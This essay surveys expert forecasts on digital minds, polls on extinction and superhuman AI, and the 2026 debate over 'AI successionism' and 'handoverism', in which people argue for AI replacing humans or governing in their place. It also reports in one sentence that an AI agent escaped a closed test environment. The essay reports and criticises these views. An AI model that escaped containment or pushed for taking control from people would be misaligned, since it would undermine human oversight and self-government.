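Caviola and Saad surveyed their 67 experts in February and March 2025. The group consisted of 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Their median estimate was a 73% chance that someone will eventually create a digital mind. They put the chance at 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

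The experts considered only digital minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, meaning the capacity to benefit or be harmed in ways that matter morally. To forecast growth, they had to assume that the first such mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. The last column of the table, which is not from the survey, gives the human share of total capacity for a population of 8.2 billion people.

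| Median years after the first digital mind | Combined capacity of digital minds | Human share of total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 humans | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1 million humans | 99.99% |
| 5 | 1 billion humans | 89% |
| 10 | 1 trillion humans | 0.8% |

On these figures, humans would still have most of the world's welfare capacity five years after the first digital mind appeared, but less than a hundredth of it after ten. If growth were steady between those two points, digital minds would overtake humans after about six and a half years. In the two-rate example, AIs needed 20 years to become as rich as humans.

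The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Among respondents who did not answer "never", the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years, and the mean time to match a trillion was almost 500, because a few people expected growth to take centuries or longer. The forecasts also depend on the assumption that a digital mind has been built by 2040, which the same experts gave only a 40% chance. If that happens, digital minds are probably fairly easy to build and would probably multiply quickly.

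Some respondents thought computing power would not hold growth back for long. They pointed out that each year the compute used to train AI grows 4.6-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together is about a 14-fold gain. If a digital mind needs 10^15 operations a second, a trillion of them need 10^27, a million times the 10^21 that Restrepo cites for all of today's computers. At that rate, the gap would close in a little over five years. With Restrepo's highest estimate for the brain, 10^18 operations a second, it would take about eight.

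This calculation is probably too optimistic about hardware. Companies can increase the compute they use for training partly by devoting more of the world's existing chips to it, but they will eventually run out of chips to divert. Other respondents expected energy, money, regulation or lack of demand to slow growth. People might also decide not to create a population whose moral claims outweighed their own.

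Welfare capacity is also different from actual welfare. The experts disagreed on whether digital minds would have good lives on balance, but leaned slightly towards yes. If the good and bad digital lives cancelled out, humans could have 0.8% of the world's welfare capacity but all of its net welfare.

Whether digital minds arrive before artificial general intelligence also matters. The median respondent gave this only a 27.5% chance. If machines that can do nearly all human work arrive first and experience nothing, humans could lose most of their share of work, and perhaps of power, while still having all the welfare.

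Caviola and Saad recruited participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts. They warn that this probably gave too much weight to people who consider digital minds plausible or important. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to prove much, but the overall figure of 40% clearly depends on how many people came from each field.

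A larger survey found a similar date. Caviola and Saad report that Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the US public a narrower set of questions. In both groups, the median respondent thought there was a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. This suggests that selection did not greatly distort the timing, though people can agree on a date without having good grounds for it. All these experts answered before the AI advances of 2026, so some may now expect digital minds sooner.

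### What the public thinks of extinction and superhuman AI

The best-known experiments on attitudes to extinction are based on a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. He compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, and he expected most people to disagree.

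In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people find human extinction uniquely bad, using 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. In the basic version, participants compared a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst outcome, but only about a quarter found it uniquely bad, meaning that they thought more was lost between 80% dying and everyone dying than between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

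The answers depended on the scenario. Nearly half of participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. About three-quarters did when they read that humanity would otherwise have a future far better than the present. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people mostly think about the immediate deaths and suffering unless something directs their attention to the long run.

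None of this measures what people think about humans being a small share of all minds. The scenarios contained no digital minds, so humans remained 100% of the minds in question until the last person died. A participant who was horrified by the deaths of 80% of humanity might be quite content with a future in which humans are a secure 1% of minds, since nobody dies in it, while another might find it appalling. The experiments suggest that wording would matter a great deal, because "AI replaces humanity" brings killing to mind, unlike "most people choose to upload".

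*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports that, in 2023, 69% of US adults supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. A successful ban on sentient AI would keep digital minds from outnumbering people, but someone could support it to prevent AI suffering without caring what share of minds are human. In the same survey, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

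In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not exist until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. This figure combines two different answers, and people who gave the first may not object to a trillion such AIs.

Polls about the AI industry are even less relevant. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. A person could give both answers without having any view on digital minds.

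Critics of the AI industry sometimes claim that opposition is nearly universal. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, puts the number of people who do not want superintelligent AI to take over at about 8.3 billion, which is also his figure for the world's population. The American surveys make it plausible that most Americans are opposed, but they do not come close to showing that nearly everyone in the world is.

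A survey on the human share of minds would have to vary that share and keep everything else the same. Researchers could describe four versions of a safe and comfortable world, in which humans are 99% or 1% of minds and do or don't govern themselves. If people disliked the 1% world even when humans governed themselves, they would be objecting to the share. If they accepted both worlds when humans governed themselves and disliked both when they didn't, they would be objecting to the loss of control.

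### People who welcome successors

Google co-founder Larry Page is the most famous early example of a technologist who welcomed digital successors. Vox recounts that in 2015 he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, writes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark is summarizing a conversation, so his account may omit qualifications that Page would have made in writing.

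Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI by reward), has argued for succession by AI. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said that people should prepare for it and not resist it. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable because no single body speaks for humanity or could stop the process, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

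The last step of Sutton's argument is the weakest. The cleverest humans do not generally run the world, and Barnett has argued that clever people do not unite against everyone else. Sutton's prediction is also separate from his approval of the outcome, so a person could accept every step of his argument and still regard the result as a disaster.

People who share some of this approval met at the "Worthy Successor" symposium in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humans may not be the best beings to carry it forward. His guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

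Some of them hoped to enhance humans or upload their minds. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, and he expected only some humans to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he could accept it if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

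Vox describes such views as increasingly influential and no longer fringe. The symposium shows that some people who hold them work at leading AI companies, but the organiser chose the guests, so attendance doesn't indicate how many such people there are. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

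Musk's position has become harder to describe. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

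Torres reproduces the post and several reactions to it. The AI critic Gary Marcus took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, also read it as a claim that humans are building a successor species. This is a natural reading of the metaphor, but Musk did not write that humans should die out. He has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up with machines. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he still warns about the risks of AI. His fifteen-word post does not show whether he wants biological humans to survive alongside the machines, or in what numbers.

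### The dispute over handing control to AI

In late 2026 a wider argument began over whether people should let AI run the world even if humans survive. Ball helped to start it with a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged his audience to reject a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. In his view, his colleagues share an intuition that this is inevitable, though he did not accuse them of wanting it. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) and labelled it as his own opinion, not OpenAI's.

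Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position on X. *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises Altman's post as a promise to oppose any future in which people only do the tasks that AI systems choose to reward. O'Shei finds the promise incoherent. Programmers who refuse to use AI already fall behind their colleagues and risk losing their jobs, so he thinks AI is already setting the terms. He overstates the case, since human managers still decide whom to pay and promote, but he identifies the kind of competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

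The word "handoverism" spread after *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described conversations Teslo had in her first three weeks living in San Francisco. She uses the word for the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to AI. One man who builds AI at a large company told her that permanent disempowerment under a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could not see where else superintelligence would lead, and he thought disempowerment much better than everyone dying.

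Teslo separates this view from the wish for human extinction. Her clearest example of that wish is *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine. In Teslo's account, Davis presents creating successors as humanity's purpose and human extinction almost as a calling. Most of the people Teslo writes about want humans to live. She reads Scott Alexander, for example, as favouring a future in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI shares their values and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit.

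Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under its rule, and when most of humanity would have consented. The lack of consent is the strongest objection, because even if Alexander's condition could be met, the people who decided that it had been met would be choosing a government for everyone else.

It is unclear how common handoverism is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside AI companies. This is one writer's estimate, not a poll result. It also depends on what counts as handover, since people who would let AI run hospitals may not want it to run governments.

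Anthropic became the centre of the dispute on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also listed public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he had suggested that AIs might one day lead research projects and give orders to humans.

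On the human share of wealth, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the AIs think makes sense to reward, perhaps using standards derived from human values. Humans might be rich in such an economy, but their income would depend on the AIs' judgement. Amodei did not say that he preferred this arrangement. Altman's post reads like an answer to this passage.

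Amodei replied to Mills's report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, Castro reports. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security, any more than they should accept an autocrat who makes faster decisions. He also accused Mills of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it finish a particular task on its own, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which published the report, stood by it.

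Amodei's distinction is clear for any single task, since people keep the right to vote when a computer drives the bus. It becomes less clear when AIs do most tasks, which is how Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control. A society could still hold elections even if no human understood the economy well enough to change its direction.

Commentators disagree about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with all of Amodei's public statements and thinks Mills described Amodei's views uncharitably. Williams thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Both may be partly right, since a company's staff can hold views that its chief executive does not.

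On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather not build superintelligence at all if it would take away people's control of their own future. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

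Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did report that in September, when an AI agent got out of a closed test environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time.

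Their limits would apply to how capable each AI is, not to the number of AIs. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Because 990 billion copies of a model have the same perplexity as one, companies could obey every limit while humans became 1% of all minds. That outcome would be consistent with Altman and Brockman's promise of human control if humans stayed in charge.

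Mowshowitz doubts that any company knows how to keep it. He thinks most AI leaders see that handover is unpopular and a poor solution, but have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. Apart from not building superintelligence, the alternatives he has seen are worse or too unstable to last. He quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that for decades the most successful organisations have given more of themselves to the machines.

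Public statements by executives are weak evidence of what their companies will do. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of handing decisions to AI will feed a political backlash, which gives them a reason to sound firmly in favour of human control. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human agency for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. A commitment that requires a sacrifice, such as pausing a model, is stronger evidence than a slogan.

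### Replacement, AI control and a smaller human share

The people in these disputes hold quite different views about biological humans, although critics often group them together.

| View | Future for biological humans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AIs should replace humans | They may die out | Davis, as Teslo describes her |
| Humans should turn into something else | They may become few or disappear, ideally by choice | The transhumanists at the symposium |
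| AIs should govern, if they are good enough | They survive but do not rule | Alexander, as Teslo reads him |
| AIs will govern, whether or not this is good | They survive, with luck | The AI developer Teslo quotes |
| Humans will be a shrinking fraction of the world | They may live well or badly | Barnett in 2024 |

A person can hold more than one of these views. Sutton, for example, both predicts and welcomes succession. But the last view does not imply any of the first four, since humans could become a small minority and still control their own affairs.

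The label "AI successionism" applies to only some entries in the table. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the label obscures a larger group who reject replacement by separate AIs but want people to become "posthuman", for example by uploading their minds. Torres regards many of them as favouring extinction too, because *Homo sapiens* would still disappear. On this view, the two groups disagree about which successors should replace us, and journalists who cover only successionists give the impression that everyone else wants to keep the species.

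Torres is right that the two groups differ mainly over ancestry. The biological human share of minds falls to zero whether everyone becomes an upload or AIs replace everyone. But Torres also thinks it wholly implausible that humans and posthumans could live side by side, because posthumans would see no reason to keep useless neighbours who used up resources. That prediction depends on the same uncertain questions about property, law and scarcity as the safety of any human minority. Someone who rejects it can want posthumans to exist without wanting humans to die out, so it would be unfair to count them as favouring extinction.

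More evidence about AI may narrow only some of these disagreements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pessimists and optimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy draw opposite conclusions about the danger, yet both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

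Speakers often left their values unstated, so the language models had to infer many of them. The podcast was also not a debate about succession, where values probably matter more. Koçak and colleagues found that definitions and values played a much larger part in disputes about AI companions, because people disagreed about what counts as real human connection. Similarly, Faggella and Carson could agree on exactly what AI will be able to do and when, but still disagree about whether it should replace humanity.
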